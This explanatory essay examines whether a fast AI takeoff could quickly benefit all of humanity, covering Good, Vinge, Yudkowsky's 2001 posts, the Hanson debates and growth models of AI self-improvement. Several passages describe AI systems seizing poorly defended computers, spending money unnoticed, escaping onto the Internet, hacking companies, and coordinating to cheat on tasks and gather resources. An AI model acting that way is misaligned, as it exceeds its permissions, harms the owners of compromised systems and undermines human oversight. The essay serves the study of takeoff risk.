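# Whether a fast AI takeoff could quickly bring transformative technology to all of humanity

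## What the fast scenario claims

The technological singularity, or the Singularity, is a hypothetical period in which smarter-than-human intelligence changes the world far faster than people ever have. Most accounts begin with an AI that is good at AI research. The AI improves itself, the improved version is better at the research, and repeated rounds produce a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Since the 1990s, some writers have held that this process could take as little as days or months, and that the superintelligence could then invent and build technologies that would make everyone on Earth healthier, richer and more intelligent almost at once. Critics accept parts of this account but doubt the timetable, because running experiments, building factories and changing institutions all take time.

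### The scenario of May 2001

A mailing-list archive contains a very short version of the fast timetable. In May 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the year-old Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told the list that a significant faction thought the idea of a "Slow Singularity" silly. Another member, Spike Jones, asked him whether the world's computers wouldn't be too weak for anything but a slow Singularity if someone built a seed AI that year. A seed AI is an AI that can repeatedly redesign itself to become more intelligent, though it may start out less capable than a human.

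Yudkowsky (2001) replied in *Re: making microsingularities* that the Internet already held enough computing power for an AI to become more than human, or at least enough "poorly defended" computing power, a phrase he borrowed from two acquaintances. The next obstacle was protein folding. Proteins are chain molecules whose folded shape determines what they can do, and in 2001 nobody could reliably compute that shape from the sequence. But companies would already make any DNA sequence a customer ordered, and turn DNA into protein. An AI that could predict folding could therefore design proteins as parts for tiny machines and order them by mail. This would lead to molecular manufacturing, which means building products by placing atoms or molecules precisely, with machines that could also copy themselves. (Whether proteins would work for this is a separate dispute.) Yudkowsky estimated that this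 would take "three or four days with FedEx", or one or two days if the AI could spend millions of dollars without anyone noticing. He called this slightly but not extremely optimistic.

In this scenario, nearly all the delay comes from waiting for the courier. The AI's thinking takes almost no time, though Yudkowsky gave no calculation for this. He argued instead that there were only two possibilities, neither of which gives a slow Singularity. Either the hardware of 2001 was enough for a seed AI to go all the way to superintelligence and nanotechnology, or it was so inadequate that the AI would "hum around" and have no real effect on society.

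Other members of the list disputed both halves. Robert Bradbury doubted that the AI could capture enough computers. He took a human brain to perform at least 10^16 operations a second and the Internet to consist of about 10^10 machines at 10^9 operations each, or 10^19 in all. To match one brain, the AI would have to capture one machine in every thousand, and most machines sat behind firewalls. Later the same day, answering a similar worry from another member, Yudkowsky said that he expected software to be the main constraint, so stolen computing power would bring the takeoff forward by only a few months. If AI programs improved smoothly, a program that could take off using the whole Internet would arrive only a month or two before one that could do so on the fastest supercomputer. A month or two after that, a program could take off on whatever machine its makers had used.

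Yudkowsky's dilemma is weaker than his answer about hardware. When pressed, he described the slow path as the belief that human-equivalent AI arrives and then "basically hangs around in the same place for the next fifty years". Few critics of the fast scenario believe that. A more common view, which neither of his two options covers, is that AI may well get smarter quickly while the world outside the computers changes at closer to its usual speed.

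### Good, Vinge and the 1998 discussion

The self-improvement argument was by then 36 years old. I. J. Good, a British statistician, set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that one would be built in the twentieth century, and he believed that human survival depended on building one early. The argument does not establish how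 long each round of design takes, or how much better each new machine is than the last.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the Singularity its present meaning at a NASA-sponsored symposium. John von Neumann had earlier used the word for ordinary technological progress, but Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, reserved it for what follows the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He saw four ways to create such intelligence: intelligent computers, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

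Vinge expected speed because of an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection can test variations on them. Humans solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can run what-ifs in their heads. Machines that run what-ifs faster still should open a similar gap. The analogy fits problems that a mind can solve by simulation, but is little guide to problems that need real-world tests. His much-repeated interval, "a month or two (or a day or two)", appears without any derivation in a rhetorical question about what things will be like after the runaway begins. He answers the question only by pointing to the rise of humankind.

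Vinge also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. He doubted that speed alone would produce the strong form, since a dog's mind would not reach human insight even with a thousand years of a dog's experience. The fast scenario usually requires strong superhumanity.

The economist Robin Hanson thought people had discussed these claims a great deal but scrutinised them very little. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* he invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and a two-week open debate followed in September 1998. Most of the later objections appear there in outline. Hanson argued that improvements get harder as the easy ones run out. The philosopher Max More expected that a superintelligence would have to work largely at the pace of the organisations around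 it, and the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford thought most of humanity would take no part.

### What "takeoff" means

The passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence is now called takeoff. The usual classification of its speed comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, a slow takeoff in this scheme lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Yudkowsky's 2001 posts give times ranging from days to a few months. From here on, "fast" means that range, which covers the longer of Bostrom's fast takeoffs and the shorter of his moderate ones.

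Bostrom describes the process with a simple ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how strongly the problem resists that effort. Intelligence grows explosively if the effort rises faster than the resistance. Bostrom expects the effort to jump at the "crossover", the point after which the system does most of the work of improving itself. The guide illustrates how far an ordinary company is from that point. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the improvement saves them 0.05% of their time. Google then makes its next improvement 0.05% faster, a feedback loop too small to notice. Bostrom concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely, but the guide's writer did not think the argument held.

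All these durations concern the AI's abilities, but the distinction between capability takeoff and impact takeoff matters more for whether everyone benefits. Capability takeoff is how quickly the abilities of AI systems rise, and impact takeoff is how quickly those abilities change the world outside the computers. If a system became able to do every office job in a country on a Monday, the country would look much the same on Tuesday, because no firm would have installed it yet. Conversely, an AI that acts without waiting for anyone to install it might change a great deal while its abilities were hardly rising. Good's explosion and Bostrom's three speeds are about capability, while the parcel from FedEx is about impact. An argument that establishes a fast capability takeoff does not yet establish a fast impact takeoff.

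### Speed is one claim, benefit for everyone another

The day before the FedEx post, Yudkowsky told the list that nobody would miss out. He argued that a friendly superintelligence with nanotechnology would not notice money, the "pieces of green paper" that others seemed to think people needed to take part. He expected the world's last hunter-gatherers to "join the transhuman club the same day I do".

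That hope depends on the AI being "friendly", which Yudkowsky himself did not assume when he wrote in the 1998 discussion that the whole process of self-enhancement could take a fraction of a second. He also warned readers that "my first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity". He did not know whether superintelligences would upgrade people or take them apart for spare atoms. If he had to choose between superintelligences and humanity, he would side with the superintelligences, because he thought they were better able to work out what is truly good.

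His aims soon changed. In *The Plan to Singularity*, which he wrote in 1999 and revised in 2000, he set 2010, and preferably 2005, as the target for a seed AI, in order to build it before anyone could fight a war with nanotechnology. He now wrote that most of his circle wanted to share the Singularity "with as much of humanity as possible". But he defined success as the existence of at least one transhuman powerful enough to prevent catastrophe, and wrote that billions of deaths on the way would "probably count as at least a partial failure". He also proposed resisting attempts to regulate AI development, and evading any regulations that passed.

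By 2001 the project's main purpose had become to benefit humanity. Yudkowsky wanted to build what he called a Transition Guide, an AI that would develop nanotechnology safely and use it to see humanity through to whatever came next. Samantha Atkins, another member of the list, objected that the fast path assumed "a lot of 'friggin magic'" because it required people to build a superintelligence and also make it wise and friendly. She preferred to augment human beings gradually, and thought it would probably be better if the full Singularity did not happen within a decade or two. She doubted that most people would be happy with a sudden rescue, or that it would necessarily be good for them. The next day Yudkowsky's colleague Brian Atkins answered her with the moral case for haste, pointing out that 150,000 people die every day. Over a ten-year delay, that comes to roughly 550 million deaths.

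Yudkowsky replied to Samantha Atkins's first point that he did not see what friendliness had to do with it. He was right about speed, since how fast an AI becomes powerful depends on engineering. His reply is also the clearest evidence that a fast takeoff and a benefit to everyone are separate claims, because whether the last hunter-gatherers gain anything depends on what the AI does once it is powerful. Yudkowsky objected to the suggestion that the AI should go slowly on purpose, arguing that an unfriendly AI would refuse to, that somebody would build one while the friendly AIs waited, and that policymakers would put off any decision for ever.

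Yudkowsky has kept the first claim and given up on the second, at least for AI built the way companies build it now. According to the introduction to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he set out to build a superintelligence in 2000, saw in 2001 that it might not turn out friendly, and by 2003 had concluded that making it friendly would be hard. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) recounts that in April 2022, in what was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, he announced that his institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". In *The Problem*, a long statement of the position of the institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Bensinger and colleagues (2025), including Yudkowsky, wrote that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".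 In May 2026 MIRI (2026) repeated that catastrophe was the most likely result of present methods. In a passage quoted in MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal, the book calls the default outcome lethal but the situation "not hopeless", because people can still prevent anyone from building such a machine. Yudkowsky, who once planned to evade AI regulation, now wants an international agreement to stop the race.

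*The Problem* still predicts that human-level AI will quickly lead to superintelligence. Its main evidence comes from narrow tasks. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never having beaten the weakest human professionals in a match to never losing one to the best. This shows that a machine may stay at the human level only briefly. But a Go program can play itself millions of times on a computer, so its record is evidence about capability takeoff in similar tasks and about little else.

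AI has since come much closer to some of what the 2001 posts took for granted. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) reviewed the year's events in September 2026, on the book's first anniversary. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had begun in 2025 to automate software work that takes a programmer hours. By March 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation-state. In May agents at OpenAI escaped onto the Internet, and in July they began to hack other companies. Over the summer, groups of them coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. By 19 November, when the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) surveyed the newest models in *AI #195*, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz thought that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, but added that they might not.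 AI that breaks into poorly defended computers therefore now exists, but the agents that did so in 2026 did not become superintelligent within days.

### Five steps, and why one slow step matters

Five things have to happen for a fast takeoff to quickly bring transformative technology to all of humanity. The 2001 posts give a time for only some of them.

| Step | What has to happen | Time given in the 2001 posts |
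|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | A seed AI redesigns itself until it is superintelligent | "relatively short order" |
| Invention | The superintelligence works out new technology, such as machines made of protein | Part of the three or four days |
| Manufacture | Someone or something builds the first machines, and then enough of them | Three or four days for the first; nothing on quantity |
| Enhancement | The technology makes people healthier or more intelligent | None |
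| Delivery | It reaches everyone | The same day for everyone |

The steps depend on one another. Nobody can manufacture what nobody has invented, or deliver a treatment that does not work yet. If each has to wait for the one before, the total time is a plain sum:

T = t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄ + t₅

The total time is the sum of the times for the five steps, so it depends mostly on the slowest. Suppose, for illustration, that self-improvement takes a month, invention a week, manufacture a month, enhancement a year and delivery ten years. The total is a little over eleven years. An AI that did the first two steps twice as fast would save less than three weeks, whereas halving the delivery time would save five years. A case for the fast scenario therefore has to show that all five steps would be fast, since one slow step is enough to defeat it. If each step had an 80% chance of being fast, independently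 of the others, the chance that all five were fast would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

Both calculations are too pessimistic about the scenario in some respects. Steps can overlap. Factories might start on early designs while the AI is still improving, which would make the total time shorter than the sum of the steps, though never shorter than the longest step. The odds are probably not independent, because an AI clever enough to make invention very fast may also find a quicker way to manufacture. Later steps can also speed up earlier ones, as when new factories make more computers for the AI to run on. More intelligence shortens each of the five times by some amount, and most of the disagreement between the two sides is about how much.

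The speed of the last steps also depends heavily on whether the AI needs permission to act. The research group Forethought, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expects change to come on "a timescale far shorter than what human institutions are designed for", and treats this as a danger to prepare for. In 1998, More argued that the same mismatch would slow change down. Both can be right, about different AIs. The AI in the 2001 scenario uses other people's computers without permission, may spend millions without alerting anyone, and ignores money when it distributes the results, which accounts for much of its speed. An AI that needs a regulator to approve a treatment, or a government to let it build a factory, has to wait for those decisions.

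## How an AI that improves itself could speed up, and why it might not

Good's argument doesn't specify how large the improvements would be or how quickly they would come. If every improvement leads to a smaller one, the process dies out. If improvements keep coming but the first few take years, the result may be an explosion in the mathematical sense but look nothing like the fast scenario. Most of the debate since 1998 has been about the size of the improvements, although the time they take matters about as much.

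### The Transcend Point

In 1998 Max More wrote that he was sure human-level AI would come but doubted it would immediately become drastically more intelligent. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, called this the best objection anyone had raised and answered it with three quantities: power, the computing power the AI runs on; efficiency, how much intelligence it gets from a given amount of power; and intelligence, which results from the other two. In the short run power is fixed, or at least has a maximum, even if that maximum is the whole Internet. But efficiency depends on intelligence, because a more intelligent AI is better at optimising its own code. Becoming more intelligent therefore makes the AI more efficient, which makes it more intelligent still.

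The outcome then depends on how large each further gain is. Suppose a gain of one unit leads to another of half a unit, then a quarter, and so on. The total approaches two units but never exceeds it. If each gain instead leads to one that is 10% larger, the total grows without limit. Yudkowsky called the first situation a bottleneck. He called the point at which gains begin to sustain themselves the Transcend Point. His Singularity Point comes later, when the AI also adds to its own power, for instance by designing better circuits. He expected a seed AI to sit in a bottleneck and then quickly pass human intelligence in a "sharp snap upwards".

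Yudkowsky guessed that the bottleneck would be architecture, because an AI that does not understand how its own program is organised can tune its existing parts but cannot invent new ones. EURISKO, an early self-modifying program by Douglas Lenat, had stalled at this point because it could not program new domains for itself. Yudkowsky thought that once past this bottleneck, an AI with human abilities would be far more capable than a human. He pictured a Garry Kasparov who could wonder about a chess move and have a million continuations checked in a fraction of a second.

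He also raised an objection to his own argument. Humans all have roughly the same intelligence, and that level might be a universal bottleneck at which AIs would halt too. He answered that genes and the growth process wire human brains, not people themselves, so the human level is weak evidence about a system that redesigns itself. If a seed AI did get stuck at the human level, he thought better computers would free it within ten years at most, a much longer wait than days or months. He attached "no great force" to the claim that architecture was the last bottleneck.

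### Hanson's reply

On 8 September 1998, Hanson asked what these estimates were based on, if not other cases of growing intelligence. People have been improving themselves for a very long time, and judged simply by what we know and can do, we would seem vastly more intelligent than our ancestors of a hundred thousand years ago. Hanson drew three lessons from that record. First, smarter creatures find any given improvement easier to make, but they have already made the easy ones with big payoffs, and the two effects offset each other. Second, growth is social, because the whole world economy improves together. Third, easy improvements with big payoffs are very rare, so growth comes mainly from accumulating small ones. If these lessons hold, it is unclear why an isolated seed AI would find a long series of large improvements to its own design.

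The point about social growth rested on an economic argument. A few months earlier, Hanson (1998) had pointed out in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* that production needs many inputs, so dramatically improving one usually does little for output. If generating electricity cost almost nothing, the economy would change little at first, because consumers pay mostly for delivery. An AI that improved only its own algorithms might likewise soon be limited by other inputs.

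Yudkowsky answered that analogy could not settle the matter, because nature contains no self-enhancing intelligence. Evolution improves something other than itself when it shapes people, whereas a seed AI improves the system that makes the improvements. He thought such self-improvement would be either easy or very hard, and seldom anything in between. He also disagreed about the historical record, arguing that species stay much the same for ages and then change suddenly. The history of AI seemed to him "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures".

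This concedes a good deal to Hanson. If big wins are rare, the AI may take a long time to find one, and Yudkowsky did expect a long period of adding computers and fiddling with the code before the breakthrough. His examples are also better evidence that progress comes in jumps than that one jump would continue to superintelligence, since he said each earlier breakthrough ended in another bottleneck. His case therefore depends mainly on the claim that self-improvement is different in kind, which he supported with an argument about the shape of the curve but no numbers. Ten days later Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, asked him to make "short time", "rapidly" and "self-sustaining" more precise. Hanson suggested measuring intelligence by the income it could earn, and timing by economic growth rates.

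### Engelbart's mouse and the keyhole

Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the dispute in late 2008 in a long exchange of blog posts, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson began by imagining a company called UberTool that plans to improve a set of tools, use the better tools to improve them again, and keep the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

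Hanson then gave a real example. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools. His team spent years doing this, and in 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. UberTool could hardly have had a better start. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and after Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that a good tool takes thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

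Yudkowsky attributed Engelbart's failure mainly to weak "recursivity", by which he meant how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself. A mouse helps a programmer a little but doesn't change the programmer's brain.

*Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compares a self-improving AI to an investor who buys bonds. A constant investment in a bond pays the same amount each year, but if the investor uses the payments to buy more bonds, the returns grow exponentially. An AI that rewrites its own algorithms similarly feeds its gains back into the whole chain of causes that produced them. Yudkowsky argued that this process should either peter out quickly or "go FOOM", meaning rise suddenly and explosively. A gentle takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, a condition he called the "soft takeoff keyhole" and thought an AI was unlikely to meet.

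Readers disputed the keyhole argument in the comments. One observed that reinvested returns grow exponentially at any interest rate, so no special value separates fast from slow, and asked why Yudkowsky did not estimate the rate. Another, Phil, noted that Yudkowsky had said no mathematics could predict the trajectory, and asked how he could then allow an hour or a day but rule out six months. Yudkowsky replied that the keyhole was the human timescale. Most possible speeds are far slower or far faster than what people would experience as gradual, much as most of the universe is too hot or too cold to live in. Phil gave the good answer that the AI starts out on the human timescale, because people do the early work on it, perhaps for years, and it relies on the human economy for parts for some time afterwards.

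*Hard Takeoff* also describes a mechanism that does not depend on the keyhole argument. An AI might be improving so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It could then take over poorly defended computers on the Internet, or rent more, giving it 10,000 times the computing power. Yudkowsky supposed that this might make improvement only ten times faster, cutting the fifty years to five, which is still slow. But every later improvement would also run on the larger stock of machines, so a process that was dying out may become self-sustaining.

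### A reactor with late neutrons

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) named the unknown quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. In the reactor, each splitting atom gave off neutrons that split more atoms. The multiplication factor is the number of neutrons that each neutron produces, on average, in the next round. The reaction dies out if this factor is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1.

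Yudkowsky described three positions on AI in these terms. In a "fizzle", the factor is below 1 because gains rise only with the logarithm of the work. For example, if a million units of work make the AI 6 units better (the base-10 logarithm of a million), adding those 6 units to the work raises the total improvement only to 6.000003 units. In a "combustion", the factor is slightly above 1, and AIs gradually speed up the whole world economy until it doubles in somewhere between a month and a year. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. In an "explosion", the factor is far above 1, and events unfold as in the 2001 story of proteins by mail order.

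His main evidence for high returns was human evolution. Natural selection did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not become exponentially harder to produce. He admitted that this was "incredibly oversimplified". The comparison suggests that there is no barrier to improvement just below human intelligence, but it is weak evidence about improvement beyond that level.

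The reactor's multiplication factor was 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes, which gave Fermi ample time to shut it down after 28 minutes. The output grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If the factor had been 1.0006 without counting the late neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The time people have to react therefore depends on the delay between rounds, even though the factor determines whether there is a chain reaction at all.

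### The loop as a formula

Economists' growth models can express both parts of the problem. The simplest version covers the software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI software, and the better AI improves the software further, on a fixed stock of chips. Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much research the AI can do on given chips. Let E be cumulative research effort, all the work that has ever gone into AI software. Set both to 1 at the start. Then:

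A = E^r

dE/dt = kA

The first equation describes how well research pays. When E doubles, A grows by a factor of 2^r, which means that it doubles r times. So r, the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. The second equation closes the loop. Once AI does all the research, effort accumulates in proportion to A. The constant k depends on the compute, the computer processing available to the AI researchers. Putting the two together gives the growth rate of software efficiency:

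(dA/dt) / A = r k E^(r − 1)

Because E can only increase, the growth rate keeps rising if r is above 1. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate is constant and progress is exponential. If r is below 1, progress continues but slows. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reaches the same threshold in a fuller model, in which each extra percent of cumulative research raises the growth rate by r − 1 percent.

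A toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the threshold. One AI writes one research paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, two AIs need three months for the 6 and four AIs need four and a half months for the 18, so progress slows. If the second doubling instead takes only 3 papers, and each later doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, two AIs write the 3 papers in a month and a half, and each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up if the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two from one doubling to the next, because the number of AIs doubles each time.

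Diminishing returns are therefore not enough to rule out an intelligence explosion, though critics often argue as if they were. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first whether the angler is a human or a machine. For example, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. In computing, sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity every two years, took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

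There were about 21 doublings in those years, so each took only about 15% more research than the last. If the chips had been doing the research themselves, progress would have accelerated, because that increase is below the threshold of 100%. The comparison with software is loose, since making chips also needs factories. Thorstad's stronger objection is that growth has to stay explosive over many orders of magnitude. The formula assumes this by keeping r fixed, but in reality improvements may become harder to find more quickly at some stages than at others. Measured values of r for AI software have wide uncertainty and cover only the range researchers have already explored.

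The second equation also makes a strong assumption, that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much useful work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that this depends on how far people can split research into tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. In standard models, each doubling of researchers speeds progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Its author finds this implausible but still thinks a technological explosion is probable. Even a small loss of efficiency from adding researchers can turn acceleration into a slowdown. With r = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency needs about 1.78 times as much work as the last. If twice the researchers do twice the work, they finish in 89% of the time the last doubling took. If they get in each other's way and do only 1.7 times the work, they need 105% of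 that time.

AIs also do not yet do all the research. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, note a common complaint that AI agents contribute to frontier research on their own but pick only the low-hanging fruit. They liken an agent that helps to optimise an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. If agents cannot do the harder research, just as a robot might not reach the upper branches, people still set the pace of that work and AI is not yet improving itself without them.

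Other omissions make the formula understate the possible speed-up. It counts only gains in efficiency, so AIs become more numerous or faster but not more intelligent. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) says models of this kind really describe a "labour explosion" and give something of a lower bound, because an AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. The formula also leaves out the rest of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds feedback between different fields of research, and from higher output to more research funding. Growth becomes explosive if all these loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of work elsewhere leads within six years to a mathematical singularity, meaning growth without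 limit by a definite date, though this is far slower than the 2001 scenario.

### How long ten doublings take

The formula also gives times. Each doubling of A needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, and twice the workforce does it, so each takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. Let T be the time the first doubling takes. If r is above 1, the times shrink so fast that all the doublings, however many there are, fit within a total of:

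T / (1 − 2^(1/r − 1))

With r = 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the previous one. If the first doubling takes 12 months, ten doublings take about 40 months and make the software roughly a thousand times as efficient. The formula gives infinite efficiency a month or so later. If the first doubling takes one month, ten take a little over three months. With r = 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the previous one.

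| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings if the first takes 12 months | Ten doublings if the first takes 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | about 25 years | about 25 months |
| 1 | the same | 10 years | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | about 6 years | about 6 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | about 40 months | a little over 3 months |

The starting speed matters as much as r. A process that is slowing down (r = 0.8) but starts with a one-month doubling doubles ten times in about 25 months. An explosive process (r = 2) that starts with a twelve-month doubling takes about 40 months to do the same, and overtakes the slowing one only during the thirteenth doubling. In a similar example from Forethought, with r = 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, software would become about thirty times as capable in a bit under a year. That year would be very eventful for society,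 even though progress would slow afterward.

A high r cannot make up for a slow start. Even if research never got harder, doubling the number of researchers would only halve the time to the next doubling, so the total time would approach twice that of the first doubling. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described this case in 1985. If AIs took over the work behind Moore's law, and their speed first doubled in two years, the next doubling would take one year and the one after that six months, and their speed would become infinite at the end of the fourth year. For ten doublings to fit into three months, the first must take no more than about six weeks, whatever r is.

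Forethought offers a ballpark guess that full automation might cut the doubling time from about six months to one or two. With r = 2, ten doublings would then take three to seven months. So the fast timetable is possible on these assumptions, but it requires a short initial doubling time as well as high returns.

### Why the curve stops short of infinity

Hardly anyone who uses these models expects a real quantity to become infinite. If a model gives a date when that would happen, something missing from its equations must take over before then. World population grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a well-known 1960 model, which Thorstad recalls, predicted it would become infinite by 2026. The population in 2026 is a little over eight billion.

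Some limits cap how capable an AI can become. There is a best possible algorithm for any given chips, and the current kind of neural network may fall well short of it. Training data may lack what an AI would need to learn certain skills. An AI might also get stuck much earlier because of flaws in its original design. Sometimes progress looks infinite only because of the measure used. If an AI makes fewer and fewer mistakes until it makes none, its average time between mistakes goes to infinity, while its success rate only rises to 100%.

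The time each round of self-improvement takes also limits growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can reach infinity by a definite date only if that time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. In practice, a round can take seconds for changes to the tools around a model, months for a better training method, and decades for a new generation of chipmaking machines. The quickest rounds improve only a small part of the system. Once rounds can't get any shorter, and if each still improves the AI by the same proportion, growth becomes a very fast exponential, then flattens out as the AI nears its ceiling.

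The fast scenario stays fast even if progress can't speed up without limit. If r = 2, the first doubling takes 30 days, and no doubling can take less than a week, then ten doublings take about 119 days, compared with 99 without that minimum. A low ceiling on total improvement would matter far more. If the software had room for only three more doublings, progress would stop after a little more than two months, with AI eight times as efficient as when it started.

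## What limits the speed of AI research done by AI

Predicting a date with the growth formula requires values for the returns to research, the length of the first doubling, and the room left for improvement. Nobody knows any of these values well, but several groups have estimated them. In 2026 the leading laboratories also published figures on how much their own models speed up their work.

### Three loops and their delays

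AI can help improve AI in at least three ways. It can write better software. It can design better chips, which would mean taking over the research that companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML do now. With enough robots, it can also make more chips and do the mining, transport and factory construction that this requires. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats these as separate feedback loops and gives very rough figures for each.

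| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates from this loop alone | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model: about 3 months | about 50% | a trillionfold |
| Chip design | Fitting new technology into factories and making the chips: many months | about 65% | a millionfold |
| Chip production | Building new factories: years | about 80% | a hundred-thousandfold, using energy captured on Earth |

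These chances set aside regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

The software loop has the shortest delay and is the only one quick enough for the fast timetable, but it is also the most likely to slow down. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so growth should at least keep its pace unless raw materials run short. In chip design, each doubling of all research inputs has historically produced roughly five doublings of computing per dollar. Even though thinking is only one of those inputs, this leaves chip design a wide margin against slowing down, which software does not have.

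The trillionfold figure for software is mostly a guess. Forethought supposes that the first AI at the level of top human experts will take about 10^29 operations to train, whereas a human brain learns with about 10^24. The brain therefore shows that training could become a hundred thousand times more efficient. The remaining factor of ten million is Forethought's very uncertain estimate of how far software could improve beyond the brain.

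Forethought considers three outcomes fairly plausible. In the first, software quickly improves by a factor of about a thousand, then slows, and further progress has to wait for chips. In the second, feedback loops in software and chip design are too weak to accelerate progress, so it starts at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024 and becomes extremely fast only after robots have expanded industry. In the third, software improves a millionfold or more within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips. Only the third outcome resembles the fast scenario throughout, though a thousandfold improvement in software could still produce a very capable AI.

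### Estimates of r

In the growth formula, the software loop accelerates if r, the returns to research, is above 1. Epoch AI's estimates of r for several areas of AI range from 0.8 to 3.5. Davidson and Houlden's 2025 model of a software intelligence explosion uses a central value of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson and Houlden worked mainly from trends in how much less computing an AI needs to match an earlier AI's performance. They then raised the estimate to allow for new abilities and converted all gains into extra researchers working in parallel.

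At the central estimate, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 11% less time than the one before. At the top of the range, each doubling takes 39% less time, and at the bottom it takes almost three times as long. The central estimate therefore suggests that progress would accelerate slightly, but the range also includes much stronger acceleration and a sharp slowdown.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues use newer estimates of r from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Their group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Ho and Whitfill found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI, but in two of them the 90% range extends below 1.

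Chan and colleagues then calculate how fast progress could become once AI does all the research. They average Ho and Whitfill's results, which gives an r of about 1.4, and start from the present pace, with software improvements doubling training efficiency about every 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the last, so the early doublings take up most of the time. After eight or nine doublings, or about 17 months, software is several hundred times as efficient and progress is ten times as fast as now, so a year's worth at today's pace takes about five weeks. If nothing intervened, the formula would reach infinity about two months later.

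One of the averaged figures seems high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes discoveries come about 2.6 times as fast, but most models assume that extra researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If doubling the number of researchers only doubled the rate of discovery and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17.

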